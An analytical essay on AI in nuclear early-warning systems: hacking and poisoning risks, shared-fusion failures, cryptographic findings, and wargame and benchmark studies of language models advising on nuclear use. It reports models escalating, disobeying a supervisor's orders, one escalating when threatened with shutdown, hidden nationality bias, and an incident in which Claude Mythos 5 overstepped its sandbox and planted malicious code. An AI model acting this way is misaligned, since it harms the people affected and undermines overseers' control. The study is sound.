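Attackers deceived the operators at Natanz and the German radar crews of 1943 without hacking an AI system. Human analysts can be deceived too. Before D-Day, British double agents helped persuade German intelligence that the main landing would come near Calais. If a military rejected every source of warning that an enemy could deceive, it would have to give up its satellites, radio links and intelligence officers, and it would have no warning.

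The argument from hacking therefore needs another step. Its supporters have to show that AI makes the whole warning system riskier than it would otherwise be:

*added risk = risk of the whole system with AI − risk of the whole system without it*

AI can make an early-warning system more dangerous even if it reduces the number of false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sensor gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. A new classifier cuts accidental false alarms to 1 day in 100,000 but lets attackers cause them on 1 day in 50,000. The total falls to about 1 day in 33,000, less than a third of what it was. But two-thirds of the remaining false alarms are deliberate, and an enemy would time them to do the most harm.

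In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green noted that attackers could fool neural networks or poison their training data, and that nobody had a full solution. They concluded that such systems were not mature enough to run nuclear operations without human control, but thought that automation, used well, could make those operations more reliable and give leaders more time.

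### How secure is a warning system without AI?

Some of the risk that people blame on AI comes from computers in general. Many parts of the American nuclear command system used analogue technology and are only now becoming digital. Hays warns that this exposes them to attacks on software, networks and suppliers that the old equipment faced in a different form or not at all. A government that rejected AI but made the digital upgrade would still face these risks, so the fair comparison is between a digital system with AI and one without it.

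The Government Accountability Office's 2018 audit of unnamed American weapons suggests that the second of these may not be very secure. Between 2012 and 2017, testers examined weapon systems under development and found serious flaws in nearly all of them. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. In another case, engineers had fixed only one of the twenty flaws found in an earlier test.

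Attackers can also use AI against systems that contain no AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers use programs that look for weak points, try to break in and learn immediately from each failure. One of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) reports that largely automated campaigns have targeted governments and police forces since at least October.

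So far these attacks have exploited familiar weaknesses, and the British agency thinks ordinary good practice would stop nearly all of them. They also leave conspicuous signs, and the FBI's list includes bursts of network traffic and new accounts created within seconds. The attacks are weak evidence about the risk to a closed warning network, but they are more worrying for the companies that supply one, because their business systems are often connected to the internet.

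AI helps defenders find the same flaws. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month. If a military refused to search its own code with AI, only its enemies would be using AI to look for flaws in it.

### The 2026 findings on cryptography

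Like banks, warning systems encrypt messages to keep them secret and add digital signatures so that the receiver can check who sent them and whether anyone has changed them.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method meant to withstand future quantum computers. It also described a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

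The next findings did concern cryptography in use. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the American government's secret communications, urged operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. In a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA said AI companies had made discoveries affecting some current cryptography, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

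Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave more detail on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said the official American post-quantum standards were unaffected and the public was in no immediate danger.

Neither the companies nor the agencies linked these findings to any nuclear system, and there is no public evidence of a link. The NSA also told operators to find and remove several older encryption methods. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the guidance did not call those methods broken and that none of them had been approved for American national security systems.

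The findings are a reason to replace old cryptography, whether or not a warning system uses AI. For early warning, replacing signature methods is more urgent than replacing encryption. An enemy can store encrypted messages now and read them years later, as the NSA warns, but a forged missile warning works only if the receiver accepts it at the time. A military can therefore prevent such forgeries by replacing its signature methods before anyone can break them. Satellites may be the slowest part to upgrade, because their hardware is hard to replace once they are in orbit.

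### When two sensors share one AI system

AI adds some risks of its own. Engineers can check ordinary software for tampering by comparing it with a clean copy, but no clean copy exists of a model whose training data was poisoned before training began. But the greatest added risk may come from merging data from sensors that used to be separate, which militaries want AI to do.

In the earlier example, two independent sensors each gave a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, and a double alarm had about a 99% chance of being real. Now suppose that both feeds pass through one AI system, and that an attacker can make it report an attack from both sensors on 1 day in 100,000. False double alarms then have two causes, accident and hacking:

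*P(both alarms | no attack) = 0.0001 × 0.0001 + 0.00001 = 0.00001001*

*P(attack | both alarms) = (0.9801 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.9801 × 0.000001 + 0.00001001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.09*

The chance that a double alarm is real has fallen from about 99% to about 9%. In 100 million days, we would expect 98 double alarms from real attacks, one from coincidence and a thousand from the hacker.

This happens because one break-in can set off both alarms, so the sensors are no longer independent. Better sensors would not help, because the result would still be about 9% even if neither sensor ever gave a false alarm by itself. To get back to 90%, the military would have to limit successful hacking to about 1 day in 10 million, or once in 27,000 years. No test could show that it had done so.

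Any shared computer can cause this problem, as NORAD's did in 1980. A merging program that used simple rules would be just as dangerous as one that used AI if an attacker could corrupt it as often.

Assuming a constant rate of hacking also makes the system look safer than it is, because hackers choose the day they strike, whereas accidents happen at random. Suppose that 1 day in 1,000 is a crisis day, that the chance of a real attack on a crisis day is 1 in 1,000, and that the hacker strikes only on those days. If the long-run average is still 1 day in 100,000, the chance of hacking on a crisis day is 1 in 100.

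| Situation | Chance of attack beforehand | Chance of hacking that day | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day, separate feeds | 1 in 1,000,000 | None | 99% |
| Quiet day, shared AI, constant rate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| Crisis day, shared AI, constant rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |
| Crisis day, shared AI, attacker waits for a crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9% |

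On a crisis day, a leader who knew only the average rate would be 99% sure of an attack when the true probability was 9%. Years without an incident would not be reassuring either, because an attacker with one good way into the system has good reason to save it.

### Who would want a false alarm, a missed attack or doubt?

A nuclear power has little reason to fake an attack by its own forces on a country that might launch on warning, because it could suffer real retaliation. A third country might want to provoke two of its enemies into destroying each other, which Cold War strategists called catalytic war. It would have to make the fake attack seem to come from the right place, probably during a crisis, and the war might harm it too. A terrorist group might not care about that harm, but it would probably lack the skill. Su and colleagues expect AI to give weaker states, including those without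 nuclear weapons, new ways to disrupt an enemy's forces, which could increase the number of possible culprits.

Smaller false alarms are more useful to an enemy. It could trigger one to learn which aircraft take off and which radio channels become busy, or trigger many so that officers stop believing them. In a conventional war, false missile alerts would disrupt the defenders at little risk to the attacker.

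Anyone planning an attack would like the other side to miss it. In a nuclear first strike, the attacker would have to hide hundreds of missiles from satellites and radars for most of their flight, and submarines could still retaliate afterwards. Hiding a few aircraft or short-range missiles for several minutes is easier and may be enough to destroy an air base. An attacker therefore has more reason, and is more able, to hide an attack from air and missile defences than from nuclear warning systems.

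Doubt about the AI is the easiest effect for an attacker to create, because the defenders only have to find signs of an intruder, even one who cannot control what the AI reports. A false claim to have broken in might be enough. An enemy might create doubt to make a government hesitate, but the government might hurry instead.

### How suspicion could lead a state to act early

Suppose a government finds an intruder in its warning network during a crisis. A spy who wants to copy documents needs much the same access as a saboteur who wants to blind the system, so the government cannot tell which it has found. The discovery makes an attack seem more likely and makes the system's reports less trustworthy.

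The risk of hacking also makes silence less reassuring. If the two sensors in the example would both detect 98% of attacks, the absence of a double alarm makes an attack about fifty times less likely. But if there is a 10% chance that an attacking enemy has blinded the system, it makes an attack only about eight times less likely.

A government with submarines that can retaliate later can wait, but one that fears losing its weapons might move its mobile missiles out of their bases, give commanders permission to fire without further orders, or agree to launch on weaker evidence. The other side would see some of this and might respond in kind. In the worst case, the government would strike first while it still trusted its equipment. There is no public case of a suspected hack leading to any of this, but the worry would apply even if AI were not especially easy to hack, as long as leaders believed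 it was and could not check quickly.

Horowitz and colleagues argue that the countries most afraid of losing their ability to retaliate are also the most likely to accept risky automation. If so, the governments that install the least trustworthy systems may also have the strongest reasons to act early.

An ordinary fault can look like an attack at first. In the autumn of 2026, outages hit Microsoft's services and several American agencies, including the NSA. Officials put most of them down to technical problems, though the Agriculture Department reported a cybersecurity incident (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Operators can also mistake an attack for a fault. In some of the tests covered by the 2018 audit, they did not suspect an attack because their systems often crashed anyway. Investigators may need days to tell the two apart,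 but nuclear warning officers have minutes. Governments could reduce the danger by deciding in peacetime to treat an unexplained failure as a reason to check other sources, and never by itself as evidence of an attack.

### Defences and their limits

Isolation is the simplest defence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than sixty specialists, suggests testing AI for nuclear systems in specialised or "air-gapped" form, the latter meaning with no connection to outside networks. An air gap would stop most automated attacks from the internet, but not a poisoned model that was already inside or an update that someone carried in. An attacker could also still use decoys to fool a warning system's sensors, since this requires no network connection.

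A separate channel that bypasses the AI addresses the shared failure. Suppose the radar's report also reaches officers by a route the AI cannot affect, and they treat an attack as confirmed only if this report agrees. An attacker who corrupts the AI on 1 day in 100,000 now also needs the radar to give a false alarm on the same day. Both happen on the same day by chance only once in a billion days, so the chance that a confirmed alarm is real rises back to about 99%.

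That figure assumes the attacker cannot also deceive the radar or break into the second route. If the same company maintains both routes, or the same software runs them, one break-in may be enough. Officers also need a rule for when the routes disagree. If they believe whichever route reports an attack, an attacker can cause a false alarm through the weaker one. If they wait for both to agree, the attacker can hide a real attack by silencing either one. The better rule depends on how the military would respond to an alarm.

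Digital signatures on the sensor data would stop an intruder from inserting invented readings in transit. Signatures alone would not stop an intruder from replaying recorded data, as happened at Natanz, because a recording of genuine data still carries a genuine signature. To prevent that, each message also needs a time or serial number that the receiver checks. A signature proves only which sensor sent the data, not that the data is correct, so the Soviet satellite's false report of five missiles in 1983 could have carried a valid signature.

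Adversarial testing means having skilled people or programs attack the system before an enemy does. It is good at finding flaws but much worse at showing that none remain. As with false alarms, ruling out rare events takes an impractical number of trials. To be 95% confident that attacks succeed less than once in 100,000 attempts, testers would need about 300,000 failed attacks in a row. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of attack they had tried, and they would have to repeat the work after each update to the model.

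AI can also help defend against hacking. It is most useful when it searches code for flaws before the system enters service, because a mistaken report then wastes only some of an engineer's time. Detecting intruders on a live network is harder because break-ins are rare, so even a good detector may raise mostly false alarms, as with missile warnings. The 2018 audit describes an intrusion detector that correctly flagged the testers, but operators had learned to ignore its warning light because it was always red.

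Some designers would go further and let AI respond to intruders by itself. But a program that can cut connections can also blind the warning system, by mistake or because an attacker has tricked it. Martin reports that David Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre thinks autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on, and that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

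### Fail-safe reviews

These defences can all fail if nobody looks at how the parts work together. A fail-safe review is a thorough, independent and regular check that nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Pentagon carried one out in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in its defence act for fiscal year 2022.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, by Isabelle Williams, argues that AI may undermine the assumptions behind earlier fail-safe reviews. Reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgement remains central to decisions. The first two assumptions may not hold for a trained model, and the third becomes doubtful if officers depend on assessments they cannot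 check for themselves. Williams wants every nuclear-armed country to hold new reviews that take AI into account.

As the calculation above suggests, the reviewers could trace each sensor's data to the President and list every computer, supplier and program that two supposedly independent feeds share. This would find dangerous overlaps in older software as well as in AI. They could also check whether the output of unapproved language models feeds into the assessment.

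Reviews also have weaknesses. They happen every few years, while a model may change every few months. Their findings are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone acted on them. One country's review also gives other countries little reason for confidence, and a false alarm could lead Russia to destroy American cities however careful the Americans had been.

### Sole source, fusion layer or cross-check

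The damage a hacked AI system can do depends mainly on its place in the warning system. It may be officers' sole source of warning, a fusion layer that merges reports from several sensors, or an independent cross-check. A cross-check uses copies of the sensor data to produce a second assessment, but it cannot block or change what the sensors report.

| Role of the AI | If a hacker makes it report an attack | If a hacker makes it hide an attack |
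|---|---|---|
| Sole source | Nothing contradicts the false alarm | Nobody receives a warning |
| Fusion layer, no separate channel | Several sensors seem to confirm the false alarm | Nobody receives a warning, although the sensors worked |
| Fusion layer with a separate channel | Officers see that the sensor's own report disagrees | Officers can still see the sensor's own report |
| Independent cross-check | Officers have an unconfirmed alert to investigate | The warning arrives, but with a reason to doubt it |

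A fusion layer without a separate channel is nearly as dangerous as a sole source, and it may be more misleading, because officers think several sensors agree. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting also saw a danger that using AI to merge early-warning data would cause accidental errors. But they thought AI could still improve how intelligence and surveillance data is processed, and that there were workable ways to reduce the risks.

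The numbers are much better when AI is used as a cross-check. Suppose the two sensors keep their separate channels, so a double alarm is 99% likely to be real. An AI system then examines copies of the data and confirms 99% of real double alarms and 10% of false ones. If it confirms an alarm, the chance of attack rises to about 99.9%. If a hacker has made it confirm every alarm, its confirmation adds no information and the true chance is still 99%, the same as without AI.

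A hacker could do more harm by making the AI disagree with the sensors. If both sensors detected a real attack, officers who trusted the AI's cross-check would then put the chance that the alarm was real at only about 52%. That could delay a response, which would be serious in missile defence but less so for a country whose submarines can retaliate later. The harm would be greater still if the rules let the AI veto an alarm, since one hacked program could then suppress a warning from two working sensors.

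The risk of hacking is therefore a strong reason not to use AI as the sole source of warning or as an unchecked fusion layer, but a weak reason to reject it as a cross-check. Keeping it in that role is difficult. If the AI is usually right, a government may stop funding the older channel or officers may stop checking it, and the AI would then become the sole source without anyone having decided that it should.

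## What do AI models advise when asked how to respond to an attack?

An AI adviser may give dangerous advice even if nobody has hacked it, and researchers have looked for this in two kinds of test. In a wargame, language models play the leaders of rival countries over several turns, and each move changes the situation. In a benchmark, many models answer the same fixed set of questions. Most of these tests are about crises in general, so they are only indirect evidence of what a model would advise in the minutes after a missile warning.

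*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early wargame in which five models acted for imaginary nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons, although Fujimoto and Benz note that peaceful actions were more common than escalation. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the details of the scenario. Fujimoto and Benz also describe a 2025 study in which some of the twelve models disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes. These models are now out of date, and experiments from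 2026 are more informative.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London, reports the most detailed wargames. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

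On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The signal announced what the model would do, but it could bluff by doing something else. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne gave each one a score that the models could not see. A nuclear action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally turning into one that was one to three steps more extreme, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

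Each model played one side of a game 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself. The table shows how often each model reached or exceeded each level.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts, posturing or demonstrations | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
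| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, although it seems the most dangerous model in the last row. It reached that level twice because the accident rule escalated its actual choices, which were a "final nuclear warning" and a wider campaign of tactical strikes. Payne describes these as GPT-5.2's own choices in some footnotes, but he makes clear in the main text that they were accidents. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, by the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike. Payne invented the accident rate, so these results cannot show how likely a real accident is. They do show that a model can advise a "strictly limited" strike, as GPT-5.2 did, when one accident would turn it into all-out war.

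Payne's most widely reported figure, that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games, may be too high. A threat of strategic attack scores higher than tactical use on his scale, so a model that made the threat without firing anything would still count as having crossed the tactical threshold. Claude once described such a threat as "staying below actual nuclear use".

### What deadlines changed

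Nine of the games had no stated deadline, and in the other twelve the models knew when the game would end. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Its escalation typically peaked at nuclear posturing in open-ended games, and between a strategic threat and a final warning in games with a deadline. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of its six games with a deadline.

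This matters for early warning because launch on warning also imposes a deadline. A model that seemed restrained in open-ended tests might give much more aggressive advice when told that waiting means losing the land-based missiles. The comparison is limited because Payne set his deadlines in turns, not minutes. He also built them into particular scenarios, such as one about a regime's survival, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

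Models also misjudged their opponents at decisive moments. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier, unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic attack and won. Before two other defeats, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced. A human adviser could easily make the same mistake, but a government that buys an AI adviser to predict an enemy would hope for more accurate predictions.

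Nuclear threats rarely worked, with opponents de-escalating after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all actions.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Twenty-one games are too few for reliable percentages, but *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is based on about 380,000 answers. The researchers were from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about how far to escalate in a crisis or war and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 questions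 by changing the country that the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each question five times, with the options in random order.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it most often, in 1.9% of its answers, although it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58%.

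The models' advice depended heavily on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because a good adviser would take into account that countries have different nuclear policies and that some, such as Pakistan, threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

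Adding that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible had a smaller effect. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. Restraint in a crisis did not carry over to other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven.

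### Asking the same question twice

The answer was the same in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

| Model | All five answers the same | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
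| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Suppose, with an invented number, that a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of its answers to a certain question. An officer who asks once will probably never learn that this answer was possible. If several officers ask separately, or one officer keeps asking, the chance that it comes up at least once in *n* tries is:

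*1 − 0.8ⁿ*

That is 67% for five tries and 89% for ten. Someone who already favours a nuclear threat could therefore keep asking until the model agrees, then show the commander only that answer. A leader can see when human advisers disagree and ask them why, but can't tell from one model answer whether the next would contradict it.

Software could ask the question many times and show the commander how the answers split. In the example, the chance that most of five answers would favour a nuclear threat is only about 6%. But repetition can't reveal a fault that all the answers share. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Gemini was the most consistent model in the benchmark and also recommended nuclear use most often.

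Engineers can also turn down the randomness with which a model picks its words, so that it nearly always gives the same answer to the same question. This would mostly hide the inconsistency, because a slightly different question might still get a different answer. The problem isn't limited to multiple-choice questions. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) asked five older models to give crisis advice in their own words and found that the advice varied in substance as well as wording. It varied less for questions about a specific incident than for questions about the general situation, perhaps because there were fewer reasonable responses. If so, advice on a particular warning might be more consistent than advice on a whole crisis.

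### Reasoning in Japanese

The language a model works in can affect its advice more than the facts of the crisis do. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a board game. Alpha has nuclear weapons and its opponent has none, so a launch wins at once and nobody can retaliate. In the prompt, Alpha's leaders expect to win, and there is no mention of civilians or ethics. Touchent wrote the prompt in English, had it translated into Japanese, French and Portuguese, and ran each version 30 times.

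When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. When Alpha was already winning and had no need to launch, the rates were 40% in English and 0% in Japanese. The language made little difference when Alpha was sure to lose without a launch: the rates were 97% and 90%. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

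To find out why, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in and varied that separately from the language of the prompt. These are the launch rates when Alpha was already winning:

| | English prompt | Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Told to reason in English | 93% | 80% |
| Told to reason in Japanese | 37% | 7% |

The language of the reasoning mattered most. When it reasoned in Japanese, the model often brought up the "moral cost" or the millions of people who would die, though nothing in the prompt suggested it. Touchent's explanation is that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells on their victims. That is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data to check. Using a Claude model for the translations might also have affected the results, although Gemini Pro 3.1 became more cautious in Japanese too.

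Switching from English can make a model more or less likely to recommend a launch. When Alpha was already winning, Gemini Pro 3.1 recommended a launch in 53% of English runs, 13% of Japanese runs and 100% of French and Portuguese runs. An instruction that seems harmless can have just as large an effect. Claude Sonnet's launch rate on the English prompt rose from 40% with no instruction about how to reason to 93% when Touchent told it to reason in English. Allies who bought the same model and used it in their own languages might get conflicting advice about the same attack.

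### A test of newer models

There is much less evidence about the newer models that have since replaced many of these. The commentator Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, informally tested some of the newer models in November. In one scenario, an enemy is about to fire on a city and kill 1,000 civilians, and the only way to prevent it is a strike that would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in none of 32 runs when the civilians its strike would kill were American, in 13 when they were French and in 27 when they were Chinese. It struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China in the same scenario.

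The model's explanations never gave nationality as a reason. As the United States, it argued that the strike was proportionate because it would prevent as many deaths as it caused, but as China, it argued that equal numbers of deaths caused and prevented made the strike hard to justify. If this result holds up, a commander could not detect the bias by reading the model's reasons, because each argument is plausible on its own. The test was small, and the pattern was weaker in one related Claude model and absent in another, so the result is better treated as a reason for proper testing than as a finding about new models in general.

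In another of Fitoussi's scenarios, all five models he tested always de-escalated after a minor naval incident. When he changed the scenario so that parliament would shut the AI down if it de-escalated again, Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs, but the other models almost never did.

### Is it the model or the game?

Some of the escalation may come from the rules of the games. League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had AI players handle a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. They avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The researchers ran each version only a few times, so this is only weak evidence that goals matter.

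The same explanation fits Payne's game, where the side that escalated further generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game. A model trying to win therefore had good reason to escalate. Touchent's prompt also called for victory. These experiments are better evidence of what models advise when told to win than of what they would advise a leader who mainly wants the country to survive. But leaders do tell their advisers they want to win, and in Touchent's game GPT-5.2 nearly always recommended a launch even when Alpha was winning without one.

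Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the cause is instead the text the models were trained on. The best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve. Governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and the private discussions in which officials express doubts are rarely published. Both explanations may be right. Models in the benchmark were not told to win, and they still recommended nuclear threats fairly often but almost never recommended nuclear use.

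Panda and Reddie also object that games between AI models reveal nothing about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. That is a good reason not to forecast a war from such games, but it does not count against using them to study the models as advisers. AI Frontiers objects that Payne's experiment puts models in a role that no government would give them. This objection applies less to the benchmark, in which models gave recommendations.

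### Fixed options, right answers and human players

A list of options can force a choice the model would not otherwise make. Jensen and colleagues checked this by repeating some questions with "None of the above" added. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, or 19%, and more often on other subjects. Of the 40 alternatives they proposed, most were close to a listed option with conditions attached, and only one included a nuclear element. The list therefore probably distorts the results somewhat but does not fully explain them. The list also has no option to ask for more information, which may be the best advice when a warning is doubtful.

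The benchmark also has no correct answers. Some strategists would defend a nuclear threat in certain crises, so a model that recommends such threats more often is not necessarily a worse adviser. Inconsistency is easier to criticise, because a leader cannot sensibly rely on either answer when a model recommends both a nuclear threat and no escalation for the same situation. This happened on 11% of the escalation questions. Nobody has yet asked human experts the same questions, and they might disagree with each other just as much.

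People escalate in wargames too. In 1983, an American game called Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that left the world in ruins. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the game helped turn American policy away from the idea that leaders could control a nuclear war. League and Dawson add that games push human players towards action more than real life does. It is therefore unfair to compare models in a game with real leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945. Lamparth and colleagues more fairly compared models with experts in the same scenario, but their models are old and could not choose nuclear options.

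Nuclear use in simulations also usually stops short of all-out war. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that models tend to use nuclear weapons in a limited way against military targets, and that most of its simulations ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. This is only partly reassuring, because even limited use could kill huge numbers of people, and a real opponent might not limit its reply.

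### Would a model behave the same way in a real crisis?

All these models were playing a game, and they might have answered differently in a real crisis. Touchent presented his test as a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model that looks safe in one test could therefore recommend a launch in another.

AI models have already made the opposite mistake of treating reality as a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had given it to them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public library of computer code, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model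 kept describing the internet as a simulation.

Anthropic then showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as real in its written reasoning. The researchers also replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. In 88% of these replays, the model wrote that its target might be real, up from about 11% without the added signs, but it went ahead about as often. Only a plain statement that the target was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the software by the route it had planned.

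In 1979, officers at NORAD briefly had to treat test data as a possible attack. An AI adviser might instead mistake a real attack for an exercise, and then dismiss the warning or recommend a strike it would have opposed if the text had made clear that people would die. This extrapolates from a very different task, since the models in these incidents were told to hack something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

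The incidents also suggest that instructions can become less effective as a task goes on. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the limits of its task, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%. An instruction to avoid escalation, given at the start of a long crisis, might become less effective in the same way, and a test that asks a single question could not detect this.

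Anthropic's usual tests had not shown that Mythos 5 would behave so badly. After the incident, Anthropic built a simulation of it, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about inferring from the result how they would behave in the real world.

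Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames can expose a model's failures but cannot show that it is safe enough to influence real military planning. For that, he wants a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe for a particular use, which others can check. If a model recommends a needless launch in a wargame, buyers should take that fault seriously. The absence of such a recommendation is much weaker evidence about the model's safety, because the wargame may have lacked the deadline, language or wording that would have changed its advice.

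## Can human decision-makers catch bad advice from a machine?

The usual safeguard against bad advice from a machine is to have AI only advise and a person decide, which works only if the person would notice when the machine was wrong. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, the retired Air Force general David Deptula distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain, the process of finding and striking targets, from AI that controls it.

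### How advice can settle a decision

A commander who relies on software to summarise the evidence cannot question a report that the software left out. Agahi (2026) warns in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that an AI assessment could sway a nuclear decision while omitting important information or uncertainties.

The adviser also supplies the first estimate, and people tend to stay too close to a number they have just heard. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which volunteers watched a wheel of fortune spin, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. An officer who hears that an attack is 90% likely would probably find that number even harder to ignore, because it seems relevant.

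An adviser who lists the options limits what a decision-maker can choose. Military staff already do this when they prepare the nuclear options from which a President chooses. But people write and review those plans in peacetime, whereas a language model could propose new ones during a crisis, when there is too little time to review them properly.

Hearing advice also takes time. Suppose it takes three of the President's seven minutes or so to explain the machine's assessment and recommendation, and the senior commander's comments take another two. That leaves about two minutes to find out what the assessment was based on, which may not be enough even to reach the officers who have the sensor data.

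### What a meaningful check needs

A person's approval is a meaningful check only if that person would probably have refused a bad recommendation. This requires:

- **Time** to examine the evidence after hearing the advice and before the last moment to act.
- **Independent information**, meaning at least one source that could still be right when the machine is wrong.
- **Competence** in the subject itself and in the ways the machine tends to fail.
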